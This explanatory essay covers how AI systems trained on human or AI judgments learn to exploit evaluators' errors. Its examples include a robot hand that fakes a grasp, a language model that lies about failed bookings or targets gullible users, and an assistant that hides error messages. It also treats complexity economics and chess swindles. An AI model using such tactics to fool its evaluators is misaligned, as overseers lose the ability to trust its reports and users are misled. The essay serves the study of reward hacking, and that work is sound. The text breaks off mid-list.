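# Optimizers that steer toward situations where their human evaluators are likely to err

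## What does it mean to steer toward an evaluator's errors?

An AI system that learns from someone's judgments earns reward for whatever the judge considers good, including bad work the judge has misjudged. If judges err more often on complicated or opaque work, training may push the system toward such work. An early and often-cited example is a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train to grasp objects. They had people compare pairs of short video clips and pick the one that came closer to a grasp. OpenAI reported in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

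The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about machine learning, so they had little information about depth. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which let the evaluators estimate distances easily. OpenAI described the case in a few sentences and an animation, without counting how many clips the evaluators got wrong, so it shows how such errors can happen but not how often. The same method also taught a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A backflip is hard to specify in code but easy to recognise on video, whereas a grasp is hard to recognise from one angle.

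### How training on judgments works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method in full. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next. The policy acts, at first more or less at random. The system picks out clips of its behaviour, one to two seconds long, and shows them in pairs to an evaluator, who prefers one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score, and the scores of two clips, R(A) and R(B), fix the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A:

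P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers either one is 50 percent, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 88 percent. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, by making actions that bring reward more likely. The updated policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

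The reward model is meant to save human labour. The person evaluating the backflips worked for less than an hour while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, so nearly all of the policy's reward came from the reward model's predictions of what a person would have preferred.

Suppose the evaluator compares two clips of the hand. In one, it reaches for the object and misses; in the other, it hovers in the line of sight and seems to hold the object. The evaluator prefers the second clip, the reward model learns to score hovering higher, and the policy hovers more. Nothing in the loop checks whether the fingers touch the object. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) concludes more generally that because the reward model learns from approval, a policy can exploit any difference between what is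 good and what people rate as good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, became the standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Developers have since used other judges in place of people. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of stand-in reward: trained reward models, fixed rules (such as comparing the final answer with an answer key) and language models prompted to act as judges. Training on an AI judge's verdicts is called RLAIF. "Evaluator" and "judge" can mean any of these, as long as the verdict decides the reward.

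### Which errors a policy can use

An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong output, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. Suppose a judge sees 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 5 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 25 percent, although only 5 of the 100 verdicts are false positives. If a policy came to produce mostly wrong answers, false positives would make up a much larger share of the verdicts, even if the judge did not change.

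Reward hacking means gaining reward through flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task, and it can happen without a judge. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, the reward was the game's own score, and the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It averaged 20 percent more points than human players but never finished the race. Reward hacking is called judge hacking when the flaw is a judge's systematic error, as with the hand.

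The word "systematic" matters a good deal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is unrelated to what the policy does, and it tends to cancel over many verdicts. Bias, such as a tendency to overrate long or flattering answers, depends on features of the output that the policy controls. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training pressure builds up on the bias term, raising its average over time.

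In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with errors that depend on the model's output. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker with deliberately introduced errors. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write program-like code with an invented output. Accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound checker, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models still did mostly proper arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The damage could be severe even when the false positive rate started very low,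 because a policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on its output, which it can't do with random errors.

Random error can do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model whose training collapsed when experimenters flipped the rewards on 30 percent of the questions. But they find overall that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. In their 2017 method, Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the evaluator answers at random. This assumption doesn't help when a wrongly placed robot hand looks right to the evaluator every time.

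A judge may err systematically even on very simple outputs, such as the word "python". The worry about complex or opaque work concerns only errors that are more common where judging is hard. An output is hard to judge if a given evaluator, with given time and tools, errs more often on it. All three qualifications are needed. Adding white lines, for example, made the hand easy to judge. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator short of time or attention may effectively lack information that is available to them.

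How often an evaluator errs also depends on the policy's strength. Gupta and Joshi report that an AI verifier working without reference answers correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong outputs from a weaker model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. The same verifier rejected 49 percent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6 percent in the easiest. Harder problems can therefore lower a policy's reward as well as raise it, and which effect is larger depends on the evaluator and the task.

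### Three forms of steering

A policy can lead evaluators to err in its favour by choosing situations that are hard to judge, making errors in its outputs hard to see, or singling out evaluators who are easily misled.

An optimizer can choose situations where its evaluator is likely to err, as a chess player does by complicating a lost game in the hope of a blunder. A coding model would do this if it could solve a problem with either a short program or a sprawling one, and training had made it favour the sprawling one because reviewers catch fewer faults there. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in simulations. The researchers trained a language model on approval from simulated users who wanted to book a trip. The booking tool failed, but the users could not see this, and the model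 learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the assistant more often talked users out of the booking, which left them with no booking to judge. For example, it raised doubts about the weather in New York.

An optimizer can shape its output to change the evidence the evaluator sees while leaving the situation itself unchanged. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can hide a command's error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. A failed installation then looks the same in the log as one the assistant never attempted. If the evaluator thinks concealment is unlikely enough, they rate this log above one that shows a failure, and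 RLHF favours concealment. Lang and colleagues measure the effect as overestimation error, which is how far the value the evaluator infers from the log exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not.

The opposite distortion can also occur, where a policy puts too much effort into being easy to judge. If an evaluator is too suspicious of a silent log, the assistant may print long, detailed logs that nobody wants, just to avoid a low rating for work it did properly.

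Singling out evaluators requires information about them. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users asked a chatbot for therapy-like advice, and 2 percent of them were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes. Background details hinted at which users were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Because the researchers wrote the users' traits, we can learn little from the experiment about how many real people would give such feedback. It does show that a model can learn to exploit a rare weakness if it can recognise who has it. Paid annotators are harder to target, since a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it and has to rely on weaknesses that many annotators share.

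The forms overlap. The hand moved to a particular place, and the place produced the misleading picture.

### Complexity and persuasion

An output can also win undeserved approval by being persuasive rather than hard to check. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a reward model's weaknesses. Some of the flawed responses invoke fake authority, some agree too readily with the user, and some cover factual errors with polished writing. A judge who looked up the facts could often catch these easily. A separate category covers broken reasoning, where the argument lacks a required element, and a judge has to follow the argument to catch the flaw.

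Evaluators can miss errors in complex outputs even when they look for them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, despite having unlimited time to find them. The distinction between complexity and persuasion matters in practice because advice to ignore tone and flattery may help evaluators resist persuasion but won't help them follow a proof. Outputs often combine the two. A long technical answer may both impress and tire its reader, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

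### Selection, intention and three claims

DeepMind (2020), describing the hand, wrote that the agent had learned to "fool" the evaluator. The word suggests a plan, but training can produce this behaviour without one. Movements that happened to cover the object won comparisons, and the training updates made them more frequent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns led to the rewarded behaviour. Lang and colleagues define deception in terms of systematically producing false beliefs, and they treat work on intention as a separate line of research. In that sense, the hand's behaviour was deceptive regardless of what was happening inside the policy.

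More capable models might have something like an intention, but their behaviour in training would not reveal it. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that different motivations can lead to the same reward hacking. A model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to some long-term goal, or it might have a set of narrow habits that each happened to earn reward. A model's written reasoning does not settle the question either. Williams and colleagues found that their models nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

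Three claims are easy to run together at this point, and they need different evidence.

- The incentive exists. This is a claim about rewards: some flawed behaviour scores better than the honest alternative. One can establish it from the judge's errors without training anything. Lang and colleagues prove a result of this type for evaluators who see only part of what happened. Under their assumptions, a policy that is optimal by the feedback and not in truth must, compared with a truly optimal policy that the feedback ranks lower, either inflate its apparent results or sacrifice real value to make a good impression, and it may do both.
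- Training has followed the incentive in particular cases. This takes a trained policy and a way of checking its work that does not depend on the fooled judge. The hand is one such case, and the simulated booking assistant is another. An incentive can also go unused: *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without various hacks that would have paid, because they never tried them.
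- Models acquire a general preference for what is hard to judge. This is a much stronger claim, since such a preference would have to carry over to new tasks and to judges with other weaknesses. The hand gives no support for it, because a habit of hovering in front of one camera would explain everything the researchers saw.

The same essay gives one argument for the general claim and one against it. Narrow habits fail in unfamiliar training environments, so varied training should favour motivations that work across many of them. But developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one habit for each kind would earn as much reward as a general preference.

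## When does an agent gain by being hard to judge?

Since harder judging can lower a reward as well as raise it, whether an agent gains on balance depends largely on how often it is right. (An agent here is anything whose work an evaluator accepts or rejects, whether a policy in training or a company selling a product.)

### An accept-or-reject model

Suppose an agent is correct with probability q, and earns one point for each answer the evaluator accepts and nothing for the rest. A correct answer earns the point unless the evaluator makes a false negative error. A wrong answer earns it only through a false positive. So

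expected reward = q(1 − FNR) + (1 − q)FPR

Suppose the agent can choose between a clear format and a dense one, and the format doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. In the clear format, the evaluator accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of correct ones. In the dense format, the evaluator accepts 40 percent of wrong answers and rejects 25 percent of correct ones. These rates are invented to illustrate the incentive.

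A weak agent that is right 20 percent of the time earns 0.27 points per answer by writing clearly and 0.47 by writing densely. Most of its answers are wrong, so it gains more from extra wrong answers being accepted than it loses from correct ones being rejected. A strong agent that is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.865 by writing clearly and 0.715 by writing densely. The two formats earn the same score when an agent is right 60 percent of the time.

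The break-even point depends on how much density raises each error rate:

break-even q = rise in FPR / (rise in FPR + rise in FNR) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6

If dense writing made evaluators miss errors without making them doubt correct answers, the break-even point would be 1, and every imperfect agent would gain from writing densely. If it only made evaluators doubt correct answers, no agent would gain. Someone who measures only the false positive rate therefore can't tell which agents have a reason to write densely.

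q also varies from task to task. A policy might be right 95 percent of the time on easy prompts and 30 percent on difficult ones, in which case density would help it only on the difficult ones. Similarly, in chess, the losing side looks for complications.

### Agents that can tell when they are wrong

The strong agent above loses by writing densely because it obscures its correct answers along with its mistakes. An agent that can tell when it is wrong could write densely only in those cases, and clearly otherwise. The evaluator would then accept 95 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones.

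| Chance of being correct | Always clear | Always dense | Dense only when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 0.715 | 0.895 |

At q = 0.9 the selective agent earns 0.895, which is 0.03 more than it would earn by always writing clearly. This advantage is 0.30 × (1 − q), so it shrinks as the agent gets stronger but disappears only when the agent makes no mistakes. The gain in reward is small, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 1.2 percent to about 4.5 percent.

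The agent can gain without knowing exactly which of its answers are wrong. The break-even point of 0.6 applies to each answer separately, so writing densely helps the agent on any answer that has less than a 60 percent chance of being correct. Suppose the agent writes 10 answers out of 100 densely and only 5 of them are wrong. On average, it gains 1.5 acceptances on the wrong answers and loses 1 on the correct ones, for a net gain of 0.5.

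All of this assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay fixed. An evaluator who noticed that dense answers were usually wrong could start rejecting them, and the advantage would disappear.

### How random error can become an advantage

Because random errors that average zero tend to cancel, an agent can't raise its average score just by making them larger.

A pass mark changes this. Suppose an answer deserves 4 points out of 10 and the pass mark is 5. An exact judge always rejects it, but a judge who scores 2 points too high or too low with equal chance accepts it half the time, even though the average score is still 4. The same judge rejects an answer that deserves 6 half the time, while an exact judge would always accept it. Random error in the underlying score can therefore produce the higher false positive and false negative rates of the dense format.

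Noise in a judge's scores can also help an agent through selection. Developers sometimes have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Even if each score is unbiased, the highest-scoring answer is usually one the judge overrated. If 16 answers have the same true quality, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by about 1.77 standard deviations of the noise on average.

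*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for options of equal value. On average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim also proves that the average error can't be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero.

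Options of equal value are the worst case, because the choice between them depends entirely on the errors. The inflation shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported, as Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged in a correction. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first printed, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. Developers face the same problem when they choose the best of several models on a shared validation set. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives an exact formula for the inflation and mentions this application.

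An agent has a reason to be hard to judge when some options are noisier than others, because a noisier estimate has more room to come out on top by luck. The blogger titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* makes this point about charities, where one intervention may look better than another simply because its estimate is more uncertain. If all the options are equally noisy, the winning estimate may still be inflated, but choosing the highest score is sensible and the only harm is disappointment.

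Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on clear answers and 2 points on dense ones. The highest-scoring of 16 clear answers will then be rated about 1.77 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 16 dense answers about 3.53 points too high. Even if the dense answers were 1 point worse in true quality, the top dense answer would still score about 0.77 points higher than the top clear one.

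This works only when the errors differ between answers. Smith and Winkler note that the inflation shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, and a judge who overrated all 16 answers by the same amount would not change which one won. They also propose a correction, which is to pull each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. Noisier estimates should move further, so dense answers would lose their advantage. Ben-Haim objects that the correction requires probability distributions that the decision maker may have no way of knowing.

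A reward model can produce a similar effect by turning random errors into fixed ones that the policy can exploit. Suppose an evaluator happens to rate one dense answer 2 points too high. If people rated such answers afresh each time the policy produced them, errors in both directions would tend to cancel. But a reward model trained on that rating may give similar answers the same inflated score every time. The policy can try thousands of variations and keep moving towards those the reward model overrates most.

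Averaging four independent ratings halves the standard deviation of the error, so if dense answers are twice as noisy to judge as clear ones, they need four times as many ratings to reach the same accuracy. A developer who collects equal numbers of ratings for both will get larger errors on the dense answers, including larger errors in the policy's favour.

### What an evaluator believes about an empty log

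Lang and colleagues derive an evaluator's errors from what the evaluator believes, whereas the accept-or-reject model takes the error rates as given. In their example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and may now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. The total is 11 points if the installation succeeds, −4 if it fails, and −4 − r if it fails and the assistant hides the error message, where r measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment.

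Suppose the log shows that the driver was installed and then nothing more. Either the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the message. If p_H is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, they value the silent log at

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A log that openly shows the failure is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore earns more than showing it if 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which simplifies to

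p_H < 5/(5 + r)

This holds even when the evaluator is suspicious. With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 percent. An evaluator who is 80 percent sure that the assistant hid a failure still values the silent log at −3.8, slightly more than an open failure, because there is still a 20 percent chance that nothing went wrong. If the evaluator minds concealment more, less suspicion is enough to deter concealment. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

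The threshold doesn't depend on how often the installation succeeds, as long as it sometimes fails. By contrast, a strong agent avoids the dense format because it obscures correct work too. The assistant's trick suppresses only error messages, so a successful installation still shows up in the log. The assistant can therefore get the selective agent's advantage by using the same command every time, without knowing in advance whether the installation will fail.

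If an installation succeeds half the time, with r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, logging errors openly is worth 3.5 points on average and hiding them is worth 3. But the evaluator rates hiding at 4.5, so training on those ratings favours hiding. Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in small simulations with an artificial evaluator, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms their mathematics, but the simulations didn't test what real evaluators believe when they see an empty log.

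Greater suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation has only a 10 percent chance of success, so the assistant should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation with open logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator doesn't mark it down further because the log shows whether it failed. Training then favours an installation that will probably fail over stopping. In this setting, when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary RLHF does not lead to the right policy at any level of suspicion. Attempting the installation with errors hidden always scores better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same silent log as stopping and a success is visible.

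An evaluator would be harder to mislead if they updated their beliefs as the policy changed. If the assistant always tried to install CUDA and always hid its failures, every silent log would mean a failure, and an evaluator who knew this would value it at −4 − r. Lang and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy is not misled on average, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. In practice, an evaluator's expectations may come from earlier versions of the policy that hid errors less often.

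Another possibility is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator believes, so that it can infer the evaluator's values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, two based on the CUDA example and two on a similar one. The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing error messages, so the algorithm couldn't infer from the ratings which kind of success the evaluator preferred.

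### Economic models of complexity

A buyer who expects sellers to hide defects behind complexity can count complexity against them. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, model a market where both sides anticipate this. A designer privately decides whether to make a good or bad product and whether to simplify or complicate it. Some products are complex by nature, so the buyer can see how complex the product is but not whether the designer made it so. The buyer then examines it and forms a favourable or unfavourable impression. The more complex the product, the more often this impression is wrong, until it is no better than chance. The designer earns more from selling a bad product than a good one, but nothing if the buyer refuses.

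Asriyan and colleagues find that whether designers complicate bad products and simplify good ones depends on how much the buyer initially trusts the product.

Suppose a buyer accepts any product that is at least as likely to be good as bad, and starts out 80 percent confident that this one is good. If the product is easy to examine and the buyer's impressions are wrong 10 percent of the time, an unfavourable impression lowers their confidence to about 31 percent, and they refuse. If it is harder to examine and their impressions are wrong 25 percent of the time, an unfavourable impression lowers their confidence only to about 57 percent, and they buy anyway. Even an honest designer with a good product therefore has a reason to make it harder to examine, because this avoids losing 10 percent of sales to mistaken impressions.

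With a distrustful buyer, the reasoning runs the other way. If the buyer starts out only 20 percent confident, a favourable impression that is wrong 10 percent of the time raises their confidence to about 69 percent, which is enough for a sale. One that is wrong 25 percent of the time raises it only to about 43 percent. The designer of a bad product then does better to keep it simple and hope for a mistaken impression, since the buyer will refuse a complex one whatever they think of it. (These figures assume that complexity itself reveals nothing about quality, which is true when designers treat good and bad products alike.)

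A trusting buyer who ignores their impression of a complex product accepts every such product, so the false positive rate is 100 percent and the false negative rate is zero. A distrustful buyer rejects them all, which reverses the two rates. Strong agents avoided the dense format in the accept-or-reject model because it raised both rates. When an evaluator gives complicated work the benefit of the doubt, strong agents can gain from complexity too.

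Complexity is therefore a sign of low quality at intermediate levels of trust, where designers are more likely to complicate bad products than good ones. It does not indicate quality when trust is very low, because designers simplify everything, or when it is very high, because they complicate everything. In the model, designers never complicate the good products and simplify the bad.

Trust also affects what designers choose to make. If buyers accepted everything, designers would make only bad products, and the trust would no longer be justified. Asriyan and colleagues therefore work out quality and complexity together, and find that the two can rise together or move in opposite directions:

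- When buyers need the product more, they become less strict, and products become worse and more complex.
- When designers' interests are close enough to those of buyers, products become better and also more complex, because buyers have good reason to trust them.
- When buyers can more easily turn to another designer, products become better and simpler.

The result on competition contradicts much of the earlier research on obfuscation, in which competing firms make their products confusing so that customers find them harder to compare. In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, the buyer examines one product at a time, and complexity affects only how well the buyer can judge that product. Which result applies to a real market depends on whether complexity there makes products harder to compare or only harder to judge individually.

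The evidence from real markets and legislatures can also be interpreted in more than one way. Asriyan and colleagues cite a study of Italian legislation, which found that politicians proposed worse and more complex laws when the bureaucracy was less effective and they expected shorter legislative sessions. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that pressure to pass something made voters less strict. The study itself attributes this to voters having less chance to learn which politicians were competent.

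In the model, designers would have no incentive to make products hard to judge if simplifying a product guaranteed that the buyer could judge it perfectly. They would make only good products and keep them simple, so a buyer could take any difficulty in judging a product as evidence that the designer had something to hide. That inference fails once the buyer sometimes misjudges simple products, because a designer with a good product may also prefer not to risk a close examination.

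Asriyan and colleagues assume that buyers understand the designer's incentives and adjust their trust to match what designers do. A reward model doesn't adjust this way unless developers retrain it. If most dense answers were correct when it learned to score them highly, it will keep scoring them highly after the policy has started using density to hide its mistakes.

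## How do chess players and engines seek positions where opponents err?

The accept-or-reject model used invented error rates. In chess, researchers can measure where people make mistakes by checking their moves with computers. Programmers have also built engines that exploit those mistakes.

### Traps, pitfalls and swindles

The chess writers I. A. Horowitz and Fred Reinfeld distinguished traps, pitfalls and swindles. In a trap, players go wrong through their own efforts. In a pitfall, the opponent creates a situation in which a plausible move turns out badly. A swindle is a pitfall created by a player with a clearly lost game, and it breaks no rules despite its name.

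In *The Complete Chess Swindler* (2020), which draws on more than 800 examples, the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon argues that the best move is not always the engine's first choice. An engine rates a position by assuming that the opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't account for fatigue, impatience or time pressure. Smerdon sometimes gives two exclamation marks, the sign for a brilliant move, to a move that the engine ranks well down its list. He may also mark a move that forces checkmate as a blunder if it leaves the player very little room for error.

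*The Ultimate Guide to Defending Lost Positions in Chess* (2023) reports Smerdon's advice that a player should stop playing the objectively best move and enter "swindle mode" on concluding that the game is almost certainly lost if it goes on as before. The player then asks what the opponent wants, how they plan to get it, and what is good about the player's own position. A swindle usually makes the position worse if the opponent finds the right reply, so it suits players with little left to lose. The grandmaster John Nunn warns that players panic too early far more often than too late.

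In a 2019 game in London, the world champion Magnus Carlsen was two pawns down against Levon Aronian, with his bishops shut in. Carlsen captured a pawn, leaving one of his own pieces pinned. Aronian, playing White, could have won slowly with almost any normal move, but he thought for only 90 seconds and chose one that seemed to win at once. He had missed a rook move that blocked both a file and a diagonal.

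Some swindles work because the position looks easy rather than complicated. In the 1942 US championship, Carl Pilnick offered Samuel Reshevsky an apparent shortcut from a tedious queen ending to a simple pawn ending. Reshevsky took it, and Pilnick gave up his queen to force stalemate, which is a draw. A rule of distrusting complicated positions would not have helped Reshevsky.

Smerdon matches each of his techniques to a weakness. False shortcuts exploit impatience, and an obvious trap that conceals a deadlier one exploits overconfidence. A sudden attack exploits fear, and chaos unsettles opponents who like to be in control. He also recommends exploiting a particular opponent's known habits, which corresponds to an optimizer singling out an evaluator who is easily misled.

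### How well does a position predict a blunder?

Collections of swindles contain mainly the ones that worked, so they can't show how often difficult positions produce errors. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured this in positions with at most six pieces on the board. For each of these, a computer-generated lookup table called a tablebase gives the result with perfect play. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it worsened that result, for example by turning a win into a draw. They took 24.6 million decisions from amateur games played online and 880,000 from tournament games between top players. They left out lost positions, where no move can worsen the result and a swindler therefore has nothing to lose by taking risks.

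Their main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. It equals the chance that someone choosing moves at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, and their blunder rate roughly follows the formula

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where β is the blunder potential and c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. By this formula, a rise in blunder potential from 50 to 90 percent takes an amateur's blunder rate from about 6 to 38 percent, and a top player's from about 1 to 8 percent. Anyone who can choose which of two such positions an opponent faces therefore has a large influence on the opponent's error rate.

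Anderson and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict blunders by amateurs, using a set of decisions in which half were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Given measures of the position's difficulty, the classifier was right 75 percent of the time, and given blunder potential alone, it was right 73 percent of the time. Its accuracy was only 55 percent with the players' ratings alone and 53 percent with the time left on the clock alone. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve its accuracy. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often in positions where 90 percent of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30 percent were.

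Skill still matters, since a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200, but ratings are little help in predicting any single move. When the researchers looked at 25 common positions one at a time, rating alone predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy. In several positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The weak effect of time was measured among amateurs who had three minutes each for the whole game, so the study compares seconds with minutes and can't show what an hour of thought would do.

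People were worse than the classifier at spotting where others would err. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one in which the player had blundered. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the classifier. The classifier had an advantage because it used blunder potential, which can't be calculated without the tablebase. Still, the result shows that a program with access to the right answers can locate human errors without any information about psychology.

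Anderson and colleagues left open whether strong players steer their opponents towards positions with high blunder potential. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, call such steering one of the most important skills of top players. They note that two positions may both be drawn with perfect play, yet a grandmaster would never lose one and would struggle to draw the other. They don't measure how often players exploit this difference. It is easier to tell whether engines do so, because their programmers publish how the engines choose moves.

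### Why engines play lost positions badly

Suppose every available move loses against perfect play. After one of them, the engine is a knight down and almost any reply keeps the opponent's win, so the opponent goes wrong 2 percent of the time. After another, the engine is a rook down, but only one reply wins and the opponent misses it 30 percent of the time. An engine that assumes perfect replies picks the first move, because it loses less material. If one mistake is enough to save the game, the second move is 15 times as likely to save it. (The figures are invented.)

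Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, expose this weakness. In April 2020 Smerdon played a match against the engine Komodo, which gave him an extra knight in each game. He lost the first game through a blunder. McShane (2020), in *Swindlers' art*, reports that he then won five by steering into lifeless positions where the extra knight decided the game. These positions were easy for him to play because he was ahead.

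Chess programmers use the term contempt for settings that make an engine play as if the opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduces a version for Leela, a free, volunteer-developed engine. Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from a given position. The user enters one player's rating and the gap between the two players, and the program adjusts the three estimates to match those ratings. Ratings follow the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

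The adjustment matters because positions with the same average result can differ in how often they are drawn. Suppose that between equal players one position is drawn 90 percent of the time and another 20 percent, with wins and losses equally common in the remaining games. Both are worth half a point on average. The second position is worth more against a weaker opponent, because a difference in strength has more chances to affect the result.

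The grandmaster Matthew Sadler tried this for opening preparation with a gap of 400 points. A few minutes of analysis produced an outrageous and almost unknown idea in a well-known line. He warns that other engines continuing from such a position would aim for a worse but holdable ending, because their analysis doesn't include the assumption behind the idea. Users can also enter a negative gap to find solid lines against a stronger opponent.

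A separate objectivity setting affects the evaluation Leela displays. At 0, Leela shows its chances against the assumed opponent. At 1, it shows an estimate of the position's value between equal players, although contempt still affects which moves it chooses. Leela can therefore recommend a move whose displayed evaluation makes it look inferior. Another setting scales the contempt, so at 0.5 a 400-point gap counts as 200.

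According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), the project's first public knight-odds bot used these settings, with strength set to 2800 for the human and 3300 for the bot, and objectivity set to 0. In a game without odds, a 500-point advantage would mean an expected score of about 95 percent.

Contempt accounts for a gap in strength between the players but not for which mistakes people make. It also relied on networks trained on normal chess, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that their play deteriorated quickly as the handicap grew. When the bishops were missing, the networks seemed to evaluate the position as if the bishops were still there.

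### Search-contempt

Contempt leaves another problem, which is that a deep search finds the opponent's best replies. Leela examines a growing tree of possible continuations. On each visit, the search follows a path down the tree, adds one new position, has the network evaluate it and passes the result back up. At each position on the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

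Q is the move's average result so far for the side to move. P is the network's initial estimate of how good the move is, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high P until the search has tried them several times. After that, the search mostly visits the moves with the best results. It chooses the opponent's moves the same way, so the Q of a move that sets a trap falls as the search confirms that the opponent has a way out.

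The independent researcher Ameya Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed only what happens at the opponent's positions:

1. At positions where the engine is to move, the search works as usual.
2. At positions where the opponent is to move, it also works as usual until it has made a set number of visits.
3. The program then records how it has divided those visits among the opponent's replies, and freezes the proportions.
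4. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in the frozen proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

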